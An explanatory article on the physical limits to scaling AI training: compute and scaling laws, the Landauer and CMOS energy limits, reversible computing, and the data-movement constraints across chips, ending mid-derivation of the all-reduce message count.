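# Physical limits on the scaling of data-hungry learning systems, and how to test a claim that they are near

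## What counts as a physical limit on a learning system

A learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The best-known ones at present are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers have improved them largely by using more data, larger models and more computation, all of which require physical resources. Data takes work to gather, occupies memory chips and travels along wires, and computation turns electricity into heat. This growth has to stop somewhere, and where it stops depends on which resource runs out first and on whether the shortage comes from physics, from a particular technology or from how much anyone has built so far.

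### What a training run consumes

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with what actually came next, and shifts every parameter slightly so that the error shrinks. The text arrives cut into tokens, units of about three quarters of a word, and a large run gets through trillions of them. Engineers count the work in FLOP, one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The total for a run is its training compute, C. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens,

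C ≈ 6ND.

The six is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much computation, which adds four. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) took this shortcut from earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues and compared it with a full count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The two results differed by no more than about 10%.

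The energy a training run uses depends on its compute, C, and the efficiency of the hardware. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of training runs, reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days, using about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an installed power demand of 27 megawatts including cooling and other overheads. If the site had drawn the full 27 megawatts throughout, the run would have used 1.7 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 47 gigawatt-hours, so its efficiency was at least 2.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. Training compute equals power × duration × FLOP per joule, so a limit on one of these limits the size of a run only if the other two are also limited.

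### The scaling law of 2022, and what changed since

What a bigger run buys is an empirical matter. Hoffmann's team, at the AI company DeepMind, trained over 400 language models on between 5 and 500 billion tokens each, and fitted a formula to the error that remained at the end:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. It is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable even for an ideal reader. The other two terms are the loss added by the model's finite size and by finite data. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Researchers call a formula like this a scaling law, but it only describes a regularity that has held so far, and nothing in physics fixes its constants.

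With a fixed compute budget C, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens, so there is a best balance between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how strongly each training step changes the parameters and which Kaplan's team had not adapted to the number of tokens. To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute budget as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6%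 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb for compute-optimal training. Putting D = 20N into C ≈ 6ND gives C ≈ 120N², and so

N ≈ √(C/120) and D ≈ 20√(C/120).

The number of parameters and the amount of training data both grow with the square root of compute, so a hundred times more compute calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Demand for memory and data therefore grows much more slowly than demand for arithmetic.

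The constants published in 2022 were less reliable than the rule. Taken literally, they imply about 70 tokens per parameter, not 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the 2022 paper's figures and refitted the formula to 240 of them. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which brings the ratio back to about 20. Members of Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the published values added to the error. The two sets of constants give similar predicted losses for Chinchilla itself, 1.94 on the old fit and 1.97 on the new, but different estimates of how much improvement is left. Chinchilla is 0.25 above the floor E on the old fit and only 0.16 above it on the new.

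The square-root rule is exact only when α equals β. In general, the best N grows as C to the power β/(α+β), which is 0.51 on the new fit. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a further reanalysis found the Chinchilla result robust to sizable perturbations. The form of the equation is less certain. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different form and compares the two on runs far outside the range of the fit. The *Skaling* form's error was about a sixth of the Chinchilla form's when fitted to a reduced set of runs, but the errors were nearly equal with the full set.

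Companies mostly train models past the compute-optimal point on purpose. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains that a small model trained past this point is cheaper to run. GPT-3, from 2020, was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,875.

A second change makes N ambiguous. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model trained on 33 trillion tokens, with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active per token. That is about 670 training tokens per active parameter, but 21 per parameter overall. C depends on the active parameters, so it is about 10²⁵ FLOP, while the memory has to hold all 1.6 trillion.

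The constants also change when the data or the design improves. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a successor with 8 or 16 billion active parameters (its table lists both figures) performs about as well as the 49-billion model in the company's own tests, and attributes part of the gain to better selection of training data. The formula covers only the first, long phase of training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that improvements increasingly come from later refinement and from giving models more time to compute before they answer, although more compute in the first phase still helps.

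### How large the runs are now

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the most of any model with a public estimate. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would be enough to train a model with 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6 times), doubling every 5.2 months. Across all kinds of AI model, Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending.

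These numbers are less certain than they look. Epoch AI grades its estimates by quality, and even the best grade, "Confident", means only that the true value is within a factor of 3 in either direction. For "Speculative" entries the factor is 30. No public estimate covers the closed models released in 2026. An older Epoch AI table already listed Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶, so the published maximum has hardly moved. It is unclear from public data whether the biggest runs stopped growing or companies stopped releasing the details. If the trend continued after Grok 4, the largest run today is probably several times 5 × 10²⁶.

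Compute also does not translate directly into ability. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not judge it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked improvements in training methods that other companies had found.

### Three kinds of limit

A **law limit** is a bound that follows from a law of physics under stated assumptions, whatever the technology. No signal travels faster than light, so a message that follows the Earth's surface from London to Sydney, about 17,000 kilometres, needs at least 57 milliseconds. This minimum depends on the assumed path, since a signal that could go straight through the planet would need only about 41 milliseconds. The best-known law limit in computing is the Landauer limit, the least heat that a computer must release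 when it erases one bit of information.

A **technology limit** applies to one family of devices but might not apply to another. A tungsten filament in an old light bulb converts more of its energy into visible light as it gets hotter, but tungsten melts at about 3,400 °C, so even a perfectly made filament bulb wastes most of its electricity as heat. LEDs produce light by a different process and are several times more efficient. For AI, the relevant family is CMOS, the silicon transistor technology used in almost all current chips.

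A **supply limit** is a shortage of something that people can make or build more of. Electricity for data centres is mostly a supply limit. In a 2024 study of whether training could keep growing until 2030, Epoch AI judged that developers could arrange a rapid expansion of gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to do so.

The claim that AI is "near the limit" has no definite meaning until the speaker says which kind of limit they mean. A data centre may already draw all the power its grid connection allows, which is a supply limit, while its chips use many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more energy per operation than the Landauer limit, a law limit, requires. The remedy depends on the kind of limit. Money and a few years of building relieve a supply limit. Overcoming a technology limit requires a better device, which nobody can promise to find, and a law limit holds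 unless one of its assumptions turns out to be avoidable. Some obstacles combine more than one kind of limit. For example, the latency wall, the training size beyond which delays make a run too slow to finish in the time allowed, comes partly from the speed of light and partly from how today's chips and networks work.

### How long headroom lasts

Headroom, H, is the ratio between a limit and the value reached today. If that value multiplies by g every year, it will stand at g^t times today's level after t years, and it meets the limit when g^t = H. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

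t = ln H / ln g.

If the limit on training compute were a billion times the present level and compute grew fivefold each year, it would reach the limit in t = 20.7/1.61, or just under 13 years. The table gives other cases.

| Headroom | Years at 1.5× a year | Years at 2.5× a year | Years at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 17 | 8 | 4 |
| A million | 34 | 15 | 9 |
| A billion | 51 | 23 | 13 |
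| A trillion | 68 | 30 | 17 |

Exponential growth therefore soon reaches any fixed limit, even one that sounds remote. At the present pace, a limit 10²⁰ times above the current level would be reached in less than 29 years. Such large increases have a precedent. One small vision network in Epoch's list for 2010 took 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to train, and Grok 4, some fifteen years later, took over a trillion times as much.

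Because of the same logarithm, the date depends only weakly on the limit. If the billion in the example is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by 1.4 years. If it is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the 13 years become about 9 or about 17. The poor data on current models also matters less for this reason, since a factor of 3 in today's training compute moves the date by only about eight months.

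The assumed growth rate needs far more scrutiny than the estimate of the limit. If compute grows by a factor of 4 to 6 a year, the range Epoch gives, the billionfold headroom lasts between 11.6 and 15 years. That spread is almost as large as the effect of a thousandfold error in the limit. The time remaining also depends on which quantity the limit applies to. Under the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule, when compute grows fivefold a year, parameters and data each grow by a factor of only √5, or about 2.2, so a billionfold headroom in either would last about 26 years.

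All of this assumes constant growth, so t is a date by which the trend must have broken if it has not sped up, not a forecast that training will reach the limit then. A supply limit could slow growth much earlier. According to Epoch AI's figures, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, half the factor for the largest training runs. If both rates held, the largest run would have to double its share of the world's new chips every year. Longer runs and better use of each chip can cover the difference for a while, but the share cannot keep doubling for 13 years.

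## The minimum energy of a computation

Erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit, which Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. The limit caps the FLOP per joule of any computer that erases information. Today's chips release millions of times more heat per operation than the limit requires. Most of the excess comes from the way silicon transistors and wires work, so chips will probably reach the limits of silicon technology long before they reach Landauer's.

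### Landauer's principle

A one-bit memory has two physical states, one for 0 and one for 1. Erasing the bit means putting the memory into state 0 whatever it held before. Entropy measures how many states a system might be in. For W equally likely states it equals k_B ln W, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 before erasure, its entropy is k_B ln 2. Erasure leaves only one possible state, so the entropy falls to k_B ln 1, which is zero. *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016) starts from this loss of k_B ln 2.

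The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the memory lost. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they take in heat Q. It follows that Q/T ≥ k_B ln 2, or

Q ≥ k_B T ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The derivation does not depend on the memory's material or design, but it assumes that the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A bit that is 0 nine times out of ten has less entropy, so its minimum is a little under half as large. The derivation also assumes that the computer reuses its memory. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) points out that a computer given a supply of blank memory could store information with almost no heat. However, erasing memory to prepare that supply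 would still take energy.

Nobody measured this heat for about half a century. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes an experiment in which a laser trap held a microscopic bead, suspended in water, in one of two neighbouring wells. The left well stood for 0 and the right well for 1 (*A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*, 2025). The experimenters erased the bit by lowering the barrier between the wells, pushing the bead to one side and raising the barrier again. They tracked the bead's position throughout and calculated the heat from the changes in its potential energy. As they made the erasure slower, the average heat fell towards k_B T ln 2 and levelled off there.

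Other groups have found the same with memories closer to those in a computer. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports heat within two standard deviations of the limit for tiny magnetic islands, and the 2016 work on bit resets found good agreement with the limit using a bistable mechanical lever. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reviews a test on a single atom. It also reviews an experiment on the other half of Landauer's claim, that the minimum applies to erasing a bit and that moving one can release less heat. When electric charge crossed a resistor slowly and no information was lost, the heat was much less than k_B T ln 2.

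A result from October 2026 shows how little energy a memory bit can need and why cooling does not get round the limit. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) stored a bit in the position of a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor. An alternating current pushed the vortex back and forth between two resting places in a niobium film at 4.2 kelvin, while a magnetic sensor tracked it. In the best case, the work per cycle was 1.6 × 10⁻²² joules, only four times Landauer's limit at that temperature. The experiment did not erase anything, because the current pushed the vortex back each time. The claim that an erasure would also come within a factor of ten of the limit rests on the team's numerical analysis.

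That energy is well below the minimum for erasing a bit at room temperature. But a refrigerator that takes heat Q from a cold chip at temperature T_c and releases it into a room at T_h must release at least Q × T_h/T_c. Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so this factor cancels the reduction from cooling the chip. Four times the limit at 4.2 kelvin becomes at least four times the limit at 300 kelvin. Real refrigerators release more heat than this minimum, and Amir (2026) notes in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that refrigeration considerably reduces the device's claimed million-fold advantage over present chips. Only surroundings that are already cold, such as deep space, would lower the limit.

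### From erasures to operations

If each erasure uses 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Converting this into FLOP per joule requires an estimate of how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives a rough one. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, which erases eight bits. Intermediate results erase a few more, so Forethought rounds the total to ten. Dividing 3.5 × 10²⁰ by ten gives 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought gets 3 × 10¹⁹ because it starts from a rounder 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

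The weakest assumption here is that each operation erases ten bits. It counts only the difference between the information that enters an operation and the information that leaves it, whereas an ordinary circuit loses information at almost every gate. The simplest 8-bit multiplier has 64 AND gates and 56 small adders. If each erased about one bit, a multiplication would erase about 120, and the limit would fall to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule. Ten could also be too high, because a neural network keeps its parameters after multiplying by them, so those bits need not be erased. With suitable circuits, the number of erasures could approach zero. The figure of 3 × 10¹⁹ therefore describes an unusual computer, one that loses no information inside an operation but discards the inputs afterwards. Temperature matters much less, since the limit for a chip at 350 kelvin is only one seventh lower than for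 a chip at 300.

Landauer's principle also sets a minimum energy for learning, but it is tiny. Takahashi and Hayashi show that a learner that reuses its memory must release, over repeated cycles, at least k_B T ln 2 of heat for each bit it learns about its environment. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B can hold no more than 6.5 × 10¹² bits, for which the minimum is 2 × 10⁻⁸ joules. Training it used up to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ joules. Nearly all of that energy went on the arithmetic and data movement needed to find the parameters, so any useful limit has to apply to those operations.

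### The limit for silicon chips

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient CMOS chips could become if engineers optimised them for energy alone. The estimate is for 4-bit operations at about room temperature, on digital chips that represent data as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and turn the energy of each switch into heat. Such chips use energy in five ways, and the estimate includes three of them, which are transistors, wires and leakage. It leaves out storage, which takes very little, and the brief short circuits that occur when a gate switches, which would raise the total by a factor of 1.5 at most.

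A transistor holds its state behind an energy barrier, and random thermal motion constantly pushes electrons against it. A barrier of k_B T ln 2 would fail far too often, and reliable storage probably takes ten to a hundred times that energy. Ho and colleagues assumed a minimum of between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, based on earlier estimates.

The estimate of switches per operation starts from a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 adders, which needs 368 transistors. This is rounded down to 300 because designers can usually trim a complete circuit. The minimum is 30 switches, since typically only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in any clock cycle. The maximum of 3,000 is for a circuit with ten times as many transistors, to control the arithmetic, and with all of them switching. The H100 suggests that a tenfold overhead is realistic. It has 80 billion transistors,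 or about 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it completes per cycle. Even if only a third of those serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times the roughly 4,800 in a bare 16-bit multiplier.

The energy an operation's transistors use is the energy per switch times the number of switches. The ends of the ranges give 3.3 × 10¹⁴ to 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, with a geometric midpoint of 1.9 × 10¹⁶.

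The paper mistakenly gives k_B T ln 2 at 300 kelvin as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is roughly k_B T without the ln 2. The correct value is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The error hardly matters, because it is a factor of 1.4, while the range for the energy per switch, which came from other published estimates, spans a factor of 33.

Wires are harder to improve. A wire with capacitance C at voltage V loses ½CV² as heat when it charges and the same again when it discharges, so CV² in all. The wiring energy of one operation is then

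E = C_L × L × N × V²,

where C_L is the capacitance per metre, L the average length of a wire and N the number of wires that charge. Ho and colleagues assumed one wire for each transistor switch, so N also runs from 30 to 3,000. The other assumptions are as follows.

| Quantity | Chips in 2023 | Assumed range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
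| Average wire length | about 240 nanometres | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Supply voltage | about 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

Capacitance per metre has stayed roughly constant since at least 2007, and in its 2022 roadmap the chip industry expected no fall over the following 15 years. Thinner wires have more resistance, which delays the signal. Insulating materials that would reduce the capacitance are often too brittle to survive manufacturing, and spacing the wires further apart makes signals travel further. Lowering the voltage looks more promising because the energy depends on the square of the voltage. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but its "on" and "off" currents would then differ by a factor of only about four, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved. Earlier studies of real circuits found that energy use was lowest at about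 0.2 volts, below which leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves.

For wires alone, the paper gives a range of 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule. This is another slip, because those numbers come from using V instead of V². With V², the same assumptions give 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The final result seems to use V², because the paper's discussion of leakage mentions a best case of about 10¹⁹ for wires, and with V the overall average could not exceed 3.6 × 10¹⁵, which is lower than the published average.

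Leakage is the current that flows through a transistor even when it is off. It once looked like a serious problem, and 80 billion transistors of an older design would lose about 520 watts to it. The finned transistors that chipmakers adopted in the 2010s leak far less. Near the efficiency limit, a chip doing 10¹⁴ operations a second would use about a hundredth of a watt for switching and wires, and lose hundreds or thousands of times less to leakage. Ho and colleagues therefore left leakage out of the final sum, but warned that it could matter again at very low voltages.

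They then repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges and added the energy of transistors and wires each time. The results had a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, so the limit could easily be 10¹⁵ or 2 × 10¹⁶. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation then uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which lowers the limit to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which left room for a 207-fold improvement.

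Much of this estimate is judgement, since its ranges come from physics, industry forecasts and informed guesses. It counts the short wires inside an arithmetic unit but makes CMOS look more efficient by leaving out transfers to memory outside the chip, which use about 5 picojoules per bit and belong with the limits on moving data. It also excludes chips that compute inside their memory, send signals as light or use carbon nanotubes for wiring, any of which might be more efficient. For 8-bit operations, the CMOS limit is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ per joule, about 30,000 times lower than the Landauer-based figure. Reliable switching, ordinary gates and wires account for the difference.

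### How close the newest chips are

Nvidia lists the peak speed of Rubin, its main AI chip of 2026, as 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit and 35 × 10¹⁵ in 4-bit. It also advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ for 4-bit work, but that figure relies on the chip skipping zeros and is not comparable with the others. The chip's power consumption is less certain. AgentWiki, an unverified wiki, gives 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, which is plausible because Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 of the chips, or one for every 2.5 kilowatts including cooling and everything else.

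The table compares these numbers with those of the H100, which runs 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit speed and has no 4-bit mode. The chip columns give peak operations per joule.

| Number format | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | CMOS limit | Rubin's headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.7 to 2.2 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 130 to 170 |
| 8-bit | 2.8 × 10¹² | 7.6 to 9.7 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120 to 150 |
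| 4-bit | none | 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 240 to 310 |

The CMOS limit still leaves room for energy efficiency to improve by about two orders of magnitude. The Landauer-based figure for 8-bit operations leaves room for improvement by a factor of about four million.

Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic is 11 to 14 times as efficient as the H100's 16-bit arithmetic was four years earlier, but most of that gain comes from the shorter numbers. Rubin does 4-bit operations almost nine times as fast as 16-bit ones. In 16-bit arithmetic, it is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100. That comparison somewhat understates the improvement, because Rubin's design clearly favours the short formats. In 8-bit arithmetic, the gain is 2.7 to 3.4 times. This is roughly in line with the doubling time of about 2.7 years that Ho and colleagues cite for the efficiency of graphics chips, which would give 2.8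 times over four years.

Rubin's gain over Blackwell, the generation Nvidia was selling in 2025, also looks smaller per joule than per chip. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin does 3.5 times as much 4-bit training work as a Blackwell chip, which puts Blackwell at about 10 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a Blackwell chip draws about a kilowatt, it does around 10¹³ operations per joule. Rubin would then be 1.5 to 2 times as efficient, and the rest of its extra speed would come from using more electricity.

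Shorter formats cannot deliver gains like this for much longer. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more are possible before reaching a single bit. Under the square rule, those two would cut the energy per operation to a sixteenth. Each operation would also accomplish less, since a 1-bit number can take only two values, compared with 16 for a 4-bit number. Further improvement has to come mainly from the circuits, which are still getting better, but slowly. In June 2026 IBM presented a chip technology it calls "sub-1 nanometer", which names the manufacturing generation and not the size of the transistors. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that it is up to 70% more energy-efficient than IBM's 2-nanometre chip of 2021. If that were the only progress, efficiency would double every six or seven years.

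If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, Rubin's headroom would last 19 to 22 years. At the pace of IBM's transistors, it would last about half a century. The limit is uncertain by a factor of five, which shifts the first estimate by six years in either direction. Better use of existing chips could also bring some gains, because real training runs fall well short of peak efficiency. Llama 3.1 405B's run achieved at least 2.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule over the whole site, about a sixth of the H100's peak.

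### Computing without erasing

Both limits so far assume that computers discard information. An AND gate does this because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of the other three combinations. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The standard example is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the first two, and no information is lost. Landauer's argument then gives no minimum heat, and the charge experiment described earlier supports this.

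A reversible computer accumulates unwanted bits as it runs. It can clear them without erasing anything by copying out its final answer and then running the whole calculation backwards, which returns the working memory to its blank starting state. This takes roughly twice as many steps, plus memory for all the intermediate results. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a software tool for turning ordinary circuits into reversible ones, counts the extra wires, leftover outputs and backward steps as measurable overhead that each design must offset with energy savings.

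Reversible logic alone saves almost no energy, since nearly all the heat in today's chips comes from charging and discharging circuits abruptly. A practical design also needs adiabatic switching, in which the supply voltage rises and falls gradually. If a capacitance C charges through a resistance R over a time τ much longer than RC, the loss is about (RC/τ) × CV², compared with ½CV² for abrupt charging. When the voltage falls, most of the energy flows back into the power supply for the next cycle. Doubling τ halves the loss but also roughly halves the speed. Leakage limits the savings, because a slower chip leaks for longer during each operation.

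AI work suits trading speed for energy because the work can be split across many chips. Hannah Earley, chief technology officer of Vaire Computing, a London startup developing reversible chips, gave FirstPrinciples an example. A chip running at half the clock speed needs a quarter of the power, so two such chips do the work of one full-speed chip for half the electricity. Quanta Magazine (2025) adds that cooler chips could sit closer together, which would save space and shorten the distance data travels.

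Whether this makes economic sense depends on the price of chips. Ho and colleagues put an H100 at $30,000 in August 2023 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. At those prices, a second chip for $30,000 would save $1,500 of electricity. The trade becomes attractive only if chips get much cheaper relative to energy, or if a company cannot get more power at any reasonable price. The second condition is plausible, but a hundredfold saving would still take about a hundred times as many chips.

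The power supply is a further obstacle. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that have built adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many of the chips worked as intended, but none led to a commercially useful design. He mainly blames the inductor, which stores the returning energy between cycles. A reversible chip draws about as much current as an ordinary one and then returns most of it, so the inductor has to carry the full current every cycle, and ordinary inductors lose too much energy. He proposes superconducting inductors, which need deep cooling. By his calculation, a small chip that controls quantum computers would need one layer of them, but a large AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds. The paper presents a planning method with worked examples, and he has not built the hardware.

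Vaire's test chip, Ice River, has produced the most relevant measurements so far. In May 2025, Kahn (2025) reported the company's claim that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations, which nobody outside Vaire had yet verified. When Vaire tested the chip that August, it used about 30% less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a second-hand account, gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 megahertz. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2. If the factor is the conventional circuit's energy divided by Ice River's, the adder saved 29%, which fits the Science News figure, and the capacitors saved 44%.

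Vaire measured the factor of 1.41 on very simple circuits, and ordinary chips on the 2.7-year trend gain as much in about sixteen months. Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had concentrated on the power supply and kept the logic unoptimised, leaving competitive performance to a second chip. DeBenedictis, who does not work for Vaire, told Science News that the company was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but that it had a challenge ahead. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's chips as a proof of concept. Ice River shows that a chip can recover energy with its power supply on board, but it is still very far from the CMOS limit and even farther from Landauer's.

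### The outermost limits

Even a computer that never erased anything would have a maximum speed, set by its energy. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E above its lowest level needs at least h/4E of time to change into a state fully distinguishable from its current one, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. It can therefore make at most 4E/h such changes a second. The system must contain this energy but need not use it up. Ordinary electronics run far below this limit. A component containing 10⁻¹⁸ joules could change state up to 6 × 10¹⁵ times a second, about three million times the H100's clock rate.

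In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the bound to an imaginary one-kilogram computer. If all of its mass were available as energy, E would be mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the computer could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ elementary operations a second. Rubin does 3.5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations a second. Even if each of those is generously counted as 3,000 elementary operations, Lloyd's computer would be about 5 × 10³⁰ times faster. Lloyd assumed a volume of one litre, which would put the computer's contents at about a billion degrees.

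## Bandwidth and latency: moving data during training

A large training run spreads its arithmetic over thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. The bandwidth and latency of the links between them limit how large a run can get. Bandwidth is how many bits a link can carry each second, and latency is the delay before even a small message arrives. Adding cables increases bandwidth but doesn't reduce latency. With the chips and training methods of 2024, limited bandwidth would start to leave chips idle in runs about 40 times larger than Grok 4's. Latency would prevent runs about 40,000 times larger than Grok 4's from finishing within three months. Neither figure is a limit set by physical law, and the second depends heavily on how many tokens a model can usefully learn from at once.

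### Why chips exchange results at every step

Training Llama 3.1 405B on one H100 instead of 16,000 would have taken more than 3,000 years. In each training step, the software takes a batch of tokens and calculates the gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how a small change to that parameter would affect the model's error on the batch. Chips can calculate gradients for different tokens at the same time, but they have to add them up before any chip can continue, because the next step starts from parameters that the whole batch has changed. Without this exchange, each chip would end up with a different model, trained on a small part of the data.

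Nearly all the traffic consists of intermediate results rather than text. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which models the bottlenecks of machine-learning systems, estimates that text flows into a training server at less than a megabyte a second.

### Four ways to divide the work

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, multiplies it by large tables of parameters (matrices), and passes the result to the next layer. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide this work among chips.

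| Method | What each chip holds | What it sends | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and a share of the tokens | Its gradient | Once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each layer's matrices | Partial sums of the layer's output | After every one or two multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | The numbers for each token | Wherever one chip's layers end and the next chip's begin |
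| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in each layer | The numbers for each token, to the expert that will process it | At nearly every layer |

Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. The list of parallelism methods is complete because one matrix multiplication can be split only by tokens or by slices of the matrix, and any other method has to put different matrices on different chips.

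Tensor parallelism needs the most frequent exchanges, so engineers usually keep it within a small group of chips with very fast links. Pipeline parallelism sends much less data, but chips can sit idle while they wait for earlier layers. Software reduces the waiting by cutting the batch into pieces and feeding them through one after another. With p chips in the pipeline and m pieces, each chip is idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. For eight chips, that is 88% with one piece and 18% with 32. A schedule published in 2024 removes the idle time by postponing part of the gradient calculation, if there are at least 2p − 1 pieces.

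Large runs combine the methods. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Falcon-180B's training run divided the tokens 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways, across 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. Combining the methods moves less data than using one alone, because the traffic from each method grows with its own number of divisions, while the number of chips grows with the product of all three.

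### Adding up one number across many chips

Data and tensor parallelism both depend on an operation called all-reduce. Each of N chips starts with a number, and all of them need the total. If each message carries one partial sum, no chip can have the total until at least N − 1 messages have been sent, because every other chip's number has to reach it somehow. At that point the other N − 1 chips still lack the total, so each has to receive at least one more message. The minimum is therefore 2(N − 1) messages in all, or

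2(N − 1)/N ≈ 2

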